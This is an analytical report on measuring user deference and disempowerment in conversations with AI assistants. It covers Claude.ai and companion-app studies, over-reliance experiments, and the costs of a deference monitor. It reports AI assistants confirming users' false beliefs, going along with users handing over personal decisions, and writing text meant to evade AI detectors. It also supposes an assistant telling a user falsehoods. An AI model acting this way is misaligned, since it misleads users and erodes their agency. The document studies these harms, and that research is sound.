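Claude's users can defer to it without being disempowered, just as patients can defer to their doctors. A woman who lets Claude decide whether she should resign, and who gets the kind of life she wants, has deferred but is not disempowered by this definition. Another woman might argue with Claude for an hour and make her own decision, but base it on something false that Claude told her about her employer. She is disempowered, though a questionnaire about how much control people feel they have would probably not detect it.

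### Four kinds of wording

The rating instructions and summaries contain many phrases that could mark deference. These phrases fall into four kinds, which support different steps in inferring harm from wording.

| Kind of wording | Examples | What it could be evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Asking permission | "may I", "do you approve" | The user feels less in control |
| Subordination | "you know better than me" | The user feels less in control and may be willing to defer |
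| Delegation | "tell me what to say", "what should I do" | The user is deferring, if she then adopts the answer |
| Disowning an act | "it wasn't me" | The user has acted in a way she rejects on reflection |

Someone who asks Claude "may I sleep now" is treating Claude as if it had a say in the decision, but may go to bed whatever it answers. Similarly, someone who tells Claude that it knows better about nutrition may not change what they eat.

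Delegation is more direct evidence of deference because it is part of the behaviour itself. In one group of conversations, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest, sent its text with few or no changes, and came back for the next message. That sequence is much stronger evidence than the question "what should I say?" alone, because a user might ask it and then ignore the answer.

Disowning an act is the only one of the four signs that bears directly on harm. "I should have listened to my own intuition" is especially informative because the user is also saying that she had her own judgement and set it aside.

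A company could not expect to reproduce the results just by searching its logs for these phrases. The language model that wrote the summaries included illustrative quotations, not verbatim ones, so users may have worded things differently.

Sharma and colleagues also kept subordination separate from delegation. They told the model that a user who asks for help with a decision 20 times, but never calls Claude's judgement superior, is not treating Claude as an authority. Their ratings can therefore be used to estimate how much delegation a search for subordination would miss. About 540 conversations were rated moderate or severe for treating Claude as an authority, compared with 13,172 for action distortion potential. Even if all 540 were among the 13,172, clear statements of subordination would identify only 4% of the conversations in which users delegated heavily. Including milder phrases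 such as "you're the expert on this" would raise that maximum to about 70%.

Conversations in which users treated Claude as an authority were also more likely to contain signs of actual disempowerment. Subordination could therefore be a useful warning sign, even though it is rare. But the same model rated both from the same text. Conversation length could also explain part of the association, because a conversation with 200 exchanges has more chances than one with five to include a statement of subordination, a delegated decision and an expression of regret.

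In its summary of the study, Anthropic emphasises that users were "voluntarily ceding" their agency, and that Claude went along instead of redirecting them. The phrases in the table would not reveal cases where an assistant steered a user without being asked.

### How often the ratings were high

This table combines figures from the paper with approximate values from Anthropic's charts.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
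|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Treating Claude as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The overall rates are low partly because so many people use Claude for work. Software development came up in about 40% of conversations, and under 1% of those had a moderate or severe rating for any of the three kinds of potential. The share was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle according to the paper (9.5% in Anthropic's chart) and about 5% for health.

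These are rates per conversation, and the study did not link conversations by the same person. If severe action distortion potential were spread evenly across users, someone with 300 conversations a year would have about a 5% chance of at least one such conversation in that year. More likely, a small group of users has many of them and most users have none.

A monitor that flagged only increases in deference during a conversation would miss many cases. In most conversations with action distortion potential, the pattern was steady, and the user returned for instructions at each new decision. Reality distortion potential more often increased as the conversation went on.

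### What regret misses

Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual action distortion in about 270 conversations (0.018%). In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude wrote or helped write, mostly to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it immediately, and some blamed Claude with phrases such as "you made me do stupid things".

The 270 conversations are about 2% of those with moderate or severe action distortion potential. Heavy delegation could harm people more often than that, because the count leaves out regret that a user expressed to a friend or in a new chat.

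Suppose 1,000 users send a message that they would disown if they thought about it. If 500 never realise this, and 50 of the others tell Claude in the same conversation, the logs will reveal 5% of the cases. If a redesign of the app then encouraged people to continue old conversations, and 100 users told Claude, measured harm would double while actual harm stayed the same. (These numbers are invented.)

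Users who never notice the distortion in their beliefs are the hardest to find. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and most of those users still believed what Claude had confirmed. They wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", which someone might also write after learning something true, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the belief is false.

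Sharma and colleagues found no cases of actual value judgement distortion, probably the hardest kind of distortion for users to recognise. A woman who comes to share Claude's view that her sister is selfish will judge that view by values Claude may have helped change.

Regret, like blame, depends on how things turn out, and the messages in the group of about 50 often led to rejection, blocking or a worse argument. Treating regret as a sign of deference would also produce false alarms, since a user who wrote an angry message herself and asked Claude only to correct the spelling might still blame Claude when the message backfired.

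### High approval and a rising trend

Claude.ai users can give a response a thumbs up or thumbs down, and Anthropic keeps conversations with this feedback longer than others. Sharma and colleagues applied the same disempowerment ratings to over 500,000 of these conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations rated moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs up than average.

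User satisfaction would therefore be a poor measure of harm. A company that checked a deference detector against thumbs-down ratings might conclude that heavy delegation was good for people. But the higher ratings don't prove that users preferred to hand over their decisions, because the researchers could not see how the same people would have rated an answer that left the decision to them.

Users gave below-average ratings to conversations with signs of actual action distortion. This only weakly confirms that those users were harmed, because the signs often included regret, and someone who writes "I regretted it instantly" is likely to press thumbs down for the same reason. Ratings were also below average for actual value judgement distortion, but the researchers had found no genuine example to test the classifier for it. Users with signs of actual reality distortion still gave above-average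 ratings.

Companies use feedback like this to train preference models, which predict which answers people will like. To test whether such a model favors disempowering answers, Sharma and colleagues created 360 prompts likely to elicit them, had Claude write up to 32 answers to each, and selected the one that a preference model scored highest. Selecting answers this way did not change the share of disempowering answers much. Training on this preference model alone would therefore probably not solve the problem, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would make the problem much worse.

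The share of feedback conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The researchers used the same rating system for every month, so a change in the rater can't explain the rise. Personal topics became more common, but the rates rose within those topics too.

A change in who leaves feedback could still explain the rise. Suppose 1,000 people leave feedback and 50 of their conversations have high potential, a rate of 5%. If a better model prevents 300 complaints about simple errors, the same 50 conversations make up about 7% of the remaining 700. Users may also have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, so the new models are probably not the whole explanation.

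### Comparing Claude's ratings with a person's

To validate Opus 4.5's ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, which produced 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 260 cases (74.3%), was one level away in 77, and was further off in 13, so about 96% of its ratings were within one level of the person's.

The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, since a rater who always answered "mild" would score 75% if the four levels were equally common, and 90% if a tenth of the human's ratings were "severe". The exact matches are more informative. If the levels were equally common, chance would produce 25% exact agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.66. If both raters chose "none" 60% of the time, "mild" 20%, and the other two 10% each, chance agreement would be 42% and kappa about 0.56.

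The ratings were less accurate for action distortion potential, the scale closest to deference, than for attachment, dependence or treating Claude as an authority. Each scale had only 50 human ratings, so the margin of error for a scale with 75% exact agreement would be about 12 percentage points either way.

With only one human rater, it is also unclear how many of the disagreements were Claude's mistakes. Two people might have disagreed just as often about whether a user's requests were mild or moderate delegation.

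The test conversations came from the feedback data, and the researchers included extra severe cases so that they would have enough to test. As a result, the test can't show what share of the "severe" ratings in ordinary traffic were correct. If the model wrongly rated action distortion potential as severe in just 1 in 12,000 conversations, half of those severe ratings would be errors.

The first model, which decided which conversations to discard, may also have missed a larger share of the relevant cases in the main study than it did in testing. Its recall was almost 90% in a test on 5,000 feedback conversations, of which it discarded 78%, but it discarded 93% of ordinary conversations.

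The figures for actual disempowerment had the least validation. The researchers adjusted the instructions until the model agreed with their judgement on a handful of examples. They argue that a model prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones when they searched the larger dataset. That gives some reassurance about false alarms but little information about how many real cases the model missed.

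### Users who want to be called "Master"

Some users required Claude to address them as "Master" or to call itself their servant. These users were putting themselves above Claude, and under the rating instructions their conversations should have been rated "none" for treating Claude as an authority. The model still rated some of these conversations moderate or severe. They were the second most common type among the roughly 540 conversations with those ratings, after conversations in which users treated Claude as an expert or mentor.

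The model was probably reacting to words about hierarchy, regardless of who was above whom. A program that counted the word "master" would make the same mistake, but a large language model should be able to avoid it.

Users may also call Claude "Master" as part of role-play. Some of the conversations with this title involved fiction or sexual role-play, and a user can play a servant without letting Claude make decisions in her life. The instructions list "master" as a sign of the severe level, which may be why severe ratings on this scale were more common than moderate ones. Some titles are also ordinary politeness. One group of moderate cases included users who called Claude "Sensei", a title Japanese speakers routinely use for teachers and doctors.

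High action distortion potential doesn't always mean personal deference either. In one group, users gave Claude detailed instructions for complete news articles, mostly about politics and the military, and asked for text that would get past AI detectors. They were having Claude write for them, but may have had firm opinions already. In another group, users asked Claude to interpret tarot cards and tell them whether to contact someone or change jobs. Some of these users may have been deferring more to the cards than to Claude.

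### Deference in companion chats

Nguyen and colleagues used human readers instead of a language model to label the conversations. Users of Character.AI and Replika, two apps that offer chatbots as friends, partners or advisers, had donated their chat histories for research. The researchers removed 41 conversations that were only fictional role-play, leaving 114 from 110 adults, with 12,726 messages written by the users.

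Between three and five readers labelled each conversation for 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional over-reliance, and for 35 kinds of harm. They kept a label only if most of them agreed. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of conversations but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five conversations contained 60.7% of the messages showing any of these behaviours.

The 63.2% would be a misleading estimate of deference, because the most common behaviours were telling the chatbot about one's private life and treating it as a real companion, which is what these apps are for. The label closest to deference applied when a user gave the chatbot real authority over an emotional matter, for example by letting it decide whether her reaction to her partner was justified. It appeared in 13 conversations (11%) and 87 messages (0.7%).

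The table compares six of the behaviours. Alpha measures agreement between readers and, like kappa, corrects for chance. F1 is the best score any of the programs achieved.

| Behaviour | Messages | Conversations | Alpha | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing one's private life | 608 | 35 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Treating the chatbot as a real companion | 457 | 58 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
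| Deferring to it on emotional matters | 87 | 13 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| No longer needing to talk to other people | 5 | 5 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |

Deference was therefore one of the easier behaviours for both readers and language models to recognise. The three models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, are openly available and judged one message at a time, with up to five messages on either side for context. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one version met the researchers' standard. No version detected the two rarest, which might be among the most worrying.

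The best version found 87% of the deferential messages in the test and raised no false alarms, which gives it an F1 of 0.93 for deference. A program that flagged every message would score 0.33. The researchers chose this version from 24 combinations of model and settings, some of which scored as low as 0.57. They chose it using the same data on which they report its score, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new conversations. A live monitor also couldn't use the five later messages.

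False alarms would matter much more in practice than in the test, where one message in five was deferential. In the full set of conversations, only about one in 146 was. If the program flagged just one in 300 non-deferential messages, more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

### Is repeated deference a better warning sign?

Readers found signs of harm in 12 of the 114 conversations (10.5%). Deference and harm appeared together 20 times, but this is weak evidence that deference was harmful. The harm that most often appeared with deference was "dependency", which the researchers define partly as problematic reliance on the chatbot for guidance or decisions, so readers could count much the same behaviour as both deference and harm.

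In other cases, the harm had little to do with deference. One man told his chatbot that his wife had cheated on him, and became distressed when it responded by asking his name. A woman who couldn't afford a therapist became upset when her chatbot advised her to see one.

One user came closer to showing both deference and its possible harm. After discussing her boyfriend with a chatbot, she told it, in the researchers' paraphrase, "If we break up and everything goes badly, I'll hold you responsible." Because she wrote this before she knew the outcome, it is better evidence of deference than the same complaint after a break-up, though she may have been joking or venting.

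Nguyen and colleagues argue that companies should act on behaviours that recur or appear together, rather than on single messages. Asking a chatbot once whether to contact a girl is an ordinary request for advice. If a user keeps asking such questions, the chatbot could ask what the user thinks before recommending anything, or offer several options instead of one. The researchers think that more intrusive measures should require stronger evidence, and that an automated detector alone should never justify drastic ones.

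The study's figures support part of this argument. Acting on any single behaviour would affect nearly two thirds of the conversations, most of which contained no visible harm. But the study did not test whether repeated deference predicts harm better than a single instance, and it had little data on repetition over time. Only 63 people's histories had usable dates, and half of those covered about two and a half hours or less.

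Requiring several flagged messages before classifying a user as deferential would reduce random errors. Suppose a program wrongly flags one ordinary message in 300, and a user who never defers writes 150 messages. She has about a 39% chance of at least one wrong flag, but only about a 1% chance of three or more. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, but many errors would come from a user's habits. Someone who calls Claude "Master" every evening as a joke could be wrongly flagged each time.

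## Conversation behaviour compared with measured reliance

Chat logs alone rarely show whether a user who seemed to defer was worse off for it. Some researchers have therefore compared how people behave in a conversation with a separate outcome, such as how many of the AI's mistakes ended up in their work. In one experiment, people who pasted long passages without editing them tended to keep more mistakes. In another, people who often asked for the answer tended to do worse later without AI. These studies looked at what people did and asked for, and none tested whether people who use phrases such as "it told me to" rely more on AI.

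### Planting mistakes in an AI's answers

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people from two universities three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt. Participants used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to give particular wrong answers and defend them if anyone objected.

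| Task | Planted mistakes | Over-reliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking, with matches near the top for the moon | How much worse the person's ranking was with the AI than without it |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | Share of the 11 that appeared in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Share of the 20 that appeared in the plan |

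Each person ranked one set of items alone and the other with the AI. If someone's ranking was an average of three places per item away from the experts' without the AI and five places away with it, the difference was two. The researchers then rescaled these differences so that the lowest in the sample was 0 and the highest was 1.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and had a program group similar windows together. Several patterns went with high or low over-reliance:

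- **Copying.** While planning the trip, people with high scores typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low scores did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- **Grasp of the task.** People with low scores often began by scrolling slowly through the task page, apparently reading it. This pattern never appeared in the high-scoring groups.
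- **Going back to the AI.** In the ranking task, some people with high scores returned to the AI's answer for each item. Those with low scores tended to read the answer once and then rank the items themselves.
- **Accepting despite hesitation.** Nine people with high scores paused for a long time during the ranking task and then questioned the AI, for example by asking "But there is no air on the moon?" They tended to accept its answer anyway.

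The last pattern is a problem for any monitor that treats arguing as a sign of independence. One participant reported disagreeing with the AI until "it convinced me". However, this AI was instructed never to back down, so arguing might work better with an assistant that admits its mistakes.

Copying is also limited as evidence of reliance because it partly overlaps with the score. Anyone who pastes a paragraph containing a false admission price has put that mistake in the plan. Reading the task first is a more independent sign, because reading doesn't itself add or remove mistakes. The researchers had also told participants to use the AI and to take the work seriously or risk lower pay, so participants may have done some of the copying to follow instructions.

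Liu and colleagues do not report how many over-reliant people these patterns would catch. They kept 54 of the 154 groups of windows their program found, and 18 of those 54 had clearly high or low scores. They kept a group only if its average score in the test data was within 0.15 of its average in the training data. Because they used the test data to choose the groups, they had no fresh data for measuring accuracy. They also say they had too little data to build a predictive model.

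A person's reliance can also change between tasks. One of the high scorers who kept most of the AI's survival ranking scored low on the article, where they had used their own understanding to correct the AI's summary. A monitor that gave this person a single label would be wrong about one of the two tasks.

### Asking for the next move

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied how people perform without AI after using it. They had 139 people play the end of a game of Connect Four with an assistant, then a similar puzzle without it. Another 111 people played one puzzle with an assistant and then two without it in Othello, a game in which players capture each other's discs. A further 100 people played all three Othello puzzles without AI.

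The researchers gave the assistant, GPT-5.5, the best next move, which it could reveal on request. Three language models then labelled each message by vote. The two most important labels were thinking aloud ("If I go there, they can block my existing diagonal three") and requesting a solution ("What should I do now?"). In a check on 150 messages, the labels' agreement with a human reader's (Cohen's kappa) was 0.62 for thinking aloud and 0.94 for solution requests.

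For Othello, the table gives the correlation between the share of a player's messages with each label and the player's final disc count.

| Label | With the assistant | Later, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Requesting a solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

Players who asked for moves did better while they had the assistant and worse afterwards. One player, who wrote "where?!" and then "now?" four times, narrowly won with 33 discs but averaged 24 when playing alone.

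These correlations are too weak for judging individuals. Thinking aloud accounts for about 13% of the variation in players' later ranks, and solution requests for about 5%. If the scores followed a normal distribution, someone guessing which players would finish in the better half would be right about 62% of the time using thinking aloud and about 57% using solution requests, compared with 50% by chance.

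Li and colleagues compared all the labels in Connect Four, picked these two labels, and then tested them with new people playing Othello. Thinking aloud correlated with later performance in both games, though only at 0.18 in Connect Four. "Predict" in the paper's title means that the behaviour came before the result. The researchers didn't build a prediction rule on some players and measure its accuracy on others.

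The evidence against asking for solutions is weaker. Once the researchers accounted for thinking aloud, solution requests were no longer significantly associated with later play. They also grouped players by how often they thought aloud and how often they asked for solutions, and compared each group with people who never had AI. Only the players who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages clearly differed, finishing with about 1.8 more discs per game. Players who mostly asked for moves did not clearly do worse than people who never had AI.

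Attentive players may both think aloud more and learn more. All players made one move before the assistant became available, and neither that move nor their self-rated skill explained the association. But these measures barely predicted later performance, even among people without AI, so they can't rule out differences in ability or attention.

Later performance also measures learning, which is different from deference. The assistant could identify the best move, so a player who followed its advice was not over-relying on it. Someone who doesn't care about Othello also loses little by not learning the game.

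How people phrase a question affects the help they get. The researchers rewrote real messages and sent both versions to the assistant. When they changed questions like "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would be a good move now?", the share of replies that named the best move rose from 46% to 94%. They did not test whether rewording a player's questions would change how well that player did later.

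### Students and ChatGPT in a real quiz

Both experiments used tasks that researchers had created for them. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied 182 students at an American university who used ChatGPT during quizzes in their science, mathematics, economics and public health courses in autumn 2023. GPT-4o labelled each of the 315 conversations by whether ChatGPT's answer was correct, whether it addressed the student's question and whether the student followed it. Teaching assistants marked the final quiz answers.

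The counts below combine the twelve outcomes that the researchers distinguished.

| ChatGPT's answer | Conversations | Student followed it | Followed it and got the quiz question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 of 131 |
| Correct but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 of 2 |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 of 30 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not over-rely on ChatGPT. They note that 46 students' conversations ended in failure after the student ignored correct, relevant advice, while only 13 did so after the student followed a wrong answer. But ChatGPT was right far more often than it was wrong, so students had many more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. Relative to the number of chances for each, the two kinds of failure were almost equally common, at 22% and 23%. Students also followed wrong answers at nearly the same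 rate as correct, relevant ones, and the gap of 8 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The labels are doubtful. Students who followed wrong answers got the quiz question right slightly more often than those who followed correct ones. One reason may be that GPT-4o judged whether ChatGPT had correctly answered the student's own question, which wasn't always the quiz question. "Following" is also ambiguous. One student took a correct formula for entropy from ChatGPT but entered a temperature of 20 instead of 293. The researchers count this as following correct advice and failing, but they write when explaining the example that the student did not follow the advice.

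They also trained programs to predict whether a student would follow ChatGPT, and tested them on a fifth of the data, about 63 conversations. Always guessing "followed" would be right about 52% of the time.

| Information given to the program | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the conversation | 71% |
| Behaviour | 78% |
| Both | 78% |

The difference between 71% and 78% is only about four conversations, and each figure is the best result from five programs tested on the same data. The same student could appear in both the training and the test data. Students were more likely to follow ChatGPT's advice if they spent longer with it or if their message closely resembled the quiz question. A student who types in nearly the whole question may be handing over the whole task, but the programs predicted only whether students followed the advice, right or wrong.

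This comparison doesn't show that behaviour is a better sign of reliance than how students talk about their decisions. The text score compressed everything the student and ChatGPT wrote into eight numbers, which probably reflected the subject of the quiz more than who was making the decisions. The "behaviour" measures also included how closely the student's words matched the question.

### Actions, requests and claims about who decided

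Among actions, the evidence is strongest for pasting without editing and starting without reading the task. Among requests, it is strongest for asking for the answer without offering any reasoning. These studies contain many examples of claims about who decided, but they don't test any of them.

Li and colleagues put "I will go with it!" in the same category as "Thank you". They classified a player's complaint of having "lost comprehensively, following your advice" as a comment about the conversation. Both the acceptance and the complaint express deference more directly than "What should I do now?", but the researchers did not compare such remarks with later performance.

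Some of their transcripts also suggest that counting first-person verbs would not detect deference. One player asked for the statistically best move, was told b7, and replied "okay i played B7". Another accepted the assistant's recommendation with "ok ill go for c8", which the language models labelled as thinking aloud. Both players described the move as their own action, although the assistant had recommended it. Playing alone, the player who chose b7 averaged 26 discs and the other averaged 36.

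Liu and colleagues collected almost ideal data for testing whether people's wording about who made a decision matches their reliance on AI. After each task, participants explained in two sentences how they had reached their final answer and how they had used the AI. One participant with a low reliance score wrote "I modified GPT's responses to my own", which fits the idea that people who stay in charge describe themselves that way. But the researchers used these accounts only to interpret and illustrate the mouse and keyboard patterns. A proper test would have readers who don't know the scores judge whether each account presents the participant or the AI as making the decisions, then compare those judgments with the share of planted mistakes each participant kept.

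Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, came closer to comparing people's accounts with a separate measure. They had 47 people write an analysis and a creative piece about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analysis and an outline for the creative piece. They measured overlap between a person's text and the suggestion by dividing the number of different words found in both by the number found in either. They also measured this overlap for people who had not seen the suggestion, since two people writing about the same story will share some words anyway.

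| Task | Overlap without seeing the suggestion | Overlap after seeing it | People who said they used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 0.104 | 0.128 | 15 |
| Creative piece | 0.082 | 0.087 | 22 |

More people said they had used the suggestion in the task where their wording barely moved towards it. They may have been right, because someone can take an idea from an outline and express it in new words. Of the 37 people who reported using a suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and only 10 mentioned its wording. Writers may also have absorbed phrasing without noticing, and so not reported it.

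Welzel and Vincent distinguish adopting a suggestion from over-relying on it, and the suggestions in their study contained no planted errors. They also asked people directly about the AI, so their study doesn't show whether the same people would have mentioned its influence unprompted, which is what matters for a monitor reading ordinary messages.

### A criterion for decisions with no correct answer

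Researchers can test reliance by planting an error in a travel plan, such as a wrong admission price, but they can't do the same with a personal decision such as whether to leave a job. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring the assistant instead of the user. In one of its tests, a simulated user asks the model to make an important life decision and says they will act on its answer. The model scores well if it leaves the decision to the user. This is a reasonable test of an assistant, but it can't identify which real users defer.

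#### A first decision recorded before the advice

The most direct substitute is to ask people what they would do before they see any advice. Researchers can then count how many of those who disagreed with the assistant changed their minds to match it, known as the switch percentage. For answers on a scale, they can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

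Suppose a woman rates her inclination to resign at 30 out of 100, the assistant's recommendation amounts to 90, and she then raises her rating to 60. The weight of advice is her 30-point shift divided by the 60-point gap between her first rating and the recommendation, or 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely.

Comparing a person's answers before and after they see an assistant's advice measures influence, which isn't always deference. The person may have changed their mind because of a fact the assistant supplied rather than its opinion. Researchers could separate the two by giving some people only a recommendation and others only the relevant facts. People who change their minds after a bare recommendation have little to go on besides the assistant's judgement. A comparison group that answers twice without advice would show how many people change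 their minds anyway.

Many users have no first decision to record. Zheng and colleagues left first decisions out of their measure because students often turn to AI before they have an answer. Asking for a first decision may also change how users behave afterwards, because those who commit to a choice may defend it and those who were undecided may start to think about the question. If so, a study that requires a first decision would underestimate deference among people who normally go straight to the assistant.

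#### Consistency with values stated beforehand

Researchers could instead ask people what matters to them and check whether their decisions fit. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* shows how this might work. Its 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas in which two values conflicted. The researchers treated the option that matched a participant's higher-scoring value as the one that participant's values favoured.

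Participants then chose which of three AI advisers they would want to ask. They most often picked the one that argued from participants' own values but recommended the opposite option, choosing it in 40% of cases. This means that an interest in advice against one's apparent preference is no sign of a problem, though participants were only choosing whom to consult and might not have followed the advice.

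A more basic difficulty is that the same value can support either decision. A mother who puts her family first might turn down a promotion to spend time with her children, or accept it to pay for their education. If she accepted on an assistant's advice, a value-based criterion could wrongly count her decision as going against her values. The criterion is also of little use for people who rate the two competing values about equally. It would work best for clear conflicts, such as when a user says that honesty matters most to her and then sends a misleading message that an assistant wrote.

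#### Later regret

Regret is closest to the idea of deference that a person would reject on reflection. Sharma and colleagues found regret in Claude.ai conversations only when users happened to return and mention it, but researchers could ask everyone. They would need to ask before the outcome is known, because regret depends on how things turn out.

It would also help to ask a woman who resigned how she decided, rather than whether she chose well. She could answer yes to "Did you let the assistant settle this more than you wanted to?" and still think resigning was right. However, if researchers use her answer to test whether phrases such as "it told me to" indicate deference, they would be comparing two of her own descriptions of how much control she had. Someone who tends to describe herself as passive might give both, whatever changed her mind.

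#### Using the criteria together

Researchers could record each user's first decision, which would help identify whose choice the advice changed, and later ask those users whether they object to how they decided. They could then look for markers in the messages users wrote in between. This would require a large sample. Suppose 400 users record a first decision and the assistant recommends something else to 200 of them. If 60 switch and 15 of those later say they let the advice decide too much, the researchers have only 15 cases of unhealthy deference. A marker that appeared in 9 of the 15 would have a sensitivity of 60%, with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 92 cases, and therefore about 2,500 users.

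## What a deference monitor would cost in errors and privacy

Suppose a chat service wants to flag users whose wording suggests unhealthy deference to AI. If only one user in 1,000 has the problem, even an accurate detector will be wrong about most of the people it flags. The service could instead estimate how common unhealthy deference is among all its users, which doesn't require keeping a file on anyone. But it then couldn't tell whether a particular person had started to talk differently about her decisions, because that requires linking her conversations over months.

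### How many flags would be right?

Assume the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 users who defer unhealthily. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 people. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are right, a positive predictive value of about 8%. If *p* is the share of users with the problem, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

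The table keeps sensitivity at 90% and varies the other two numbers.

| Users who defer unhealthily | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.99% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

Better sensitivity would hardly help. If the detector in the first row caught all 1,000 true cases, 9% of its flags would be right.

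A specificity of 99% is also optimistic for a monitor that relies on wording. The invented marker "it told me to" has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 87.5%. Among a million users, if one in 1,000 deferred, it would flag 750 people correctly and 124,875 wrongly. Only 0.6% of its flags would be correct, down from 60% when one person in five deferred.

Repeated checks add errors. If the service ran its 99% detector every month and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag more than 113,000 people at least once in a year. In practice the detector would repeat many of its errors, so it would wrongly flag fewer people but flag some of them every month, including people whose language or culture favours less agentive wording.

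How much a wrong flag matters depends on what the service does next. If its staff read the flagged users' chats, they would read the private messages of 9,990 people without the problem to find 900 who have it. The service could first narrow the list with a second test, such as a set of questions for flagged users. If the questions identified 80% of the true cases and cleared 90% of the others, 720 true cases and 999 false ones would remain, so 42% of those flags would be right. But the second test has to make different mistakes from the first, and a user who jokes about obeying Claude in her chats may joke in her answers too.

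### Estimating a trend instead

A population estimate can tolerate false flags if the service knows its error rates, because it can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the detector flags 1.089% of users, and the formula correctly gives a true share of 0.1%. If unhealthy deference doubled to 0.2%, flags would rise from 10,890 to 11,780. The total would typically vary by only about 100 by chance, so an increase of 890 would stand out.

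A small change in the detector's accuracy would look the same. If specificity slipped from 99% to 98.9%, perhaps because a joke about obeying chatbots became popular, false flags would rise by 999. The service would conclude that unhealthy deference had more than doubled when it hadn't changed. To measure specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, the service would need to test the detector on about 150,000 users known not to defer unhealthily. Running the same detector on old and new conversations would rule out changes in the software as the cause, but not changes in how people write.

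Still, the service could estimate a trend from a random sample of conversations with the account names removed. A wrong flag would slightly distort the estimate, but nobody would receive a warning because of it.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. Sharma and colleagues used it for their study of Claude.ai. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with five main steps:

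1. A small language model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads some of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
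5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary could identify a person or a small organisation.

Suppose a woman in a small town tells Claude that she left her husband because it advised her to. The first step should remove the town's name, and an analyst might see only that her conversation belongs to a large group about ending relationships.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right one of 20 topics, compared with 5% for guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. To test privacy, they had a model rate 5,000 real conversations and Clio's summaries of them. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, as did 1.5% of the first summaries and none of the final group summaries. The rating model was 98% accurate on a separate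 set of 1,237 examples.

At 2024 prices, Clio could process 100,000 conversations for about $49, so money would hardly limit a deference monitor. Accuracy is a bigger problem, because Clio was tested on identifying topics, and deference is not a topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing those accuracy figures for judgements about a user's emotional state, which the original tests did not validate. Clio also tends to overstate problems. If a researcher asks how the user deferred in each conversation, the model will find some deference in every one, even in a request for a book recommendation. The appendix recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable" and using fixed categories to measure how common something is.

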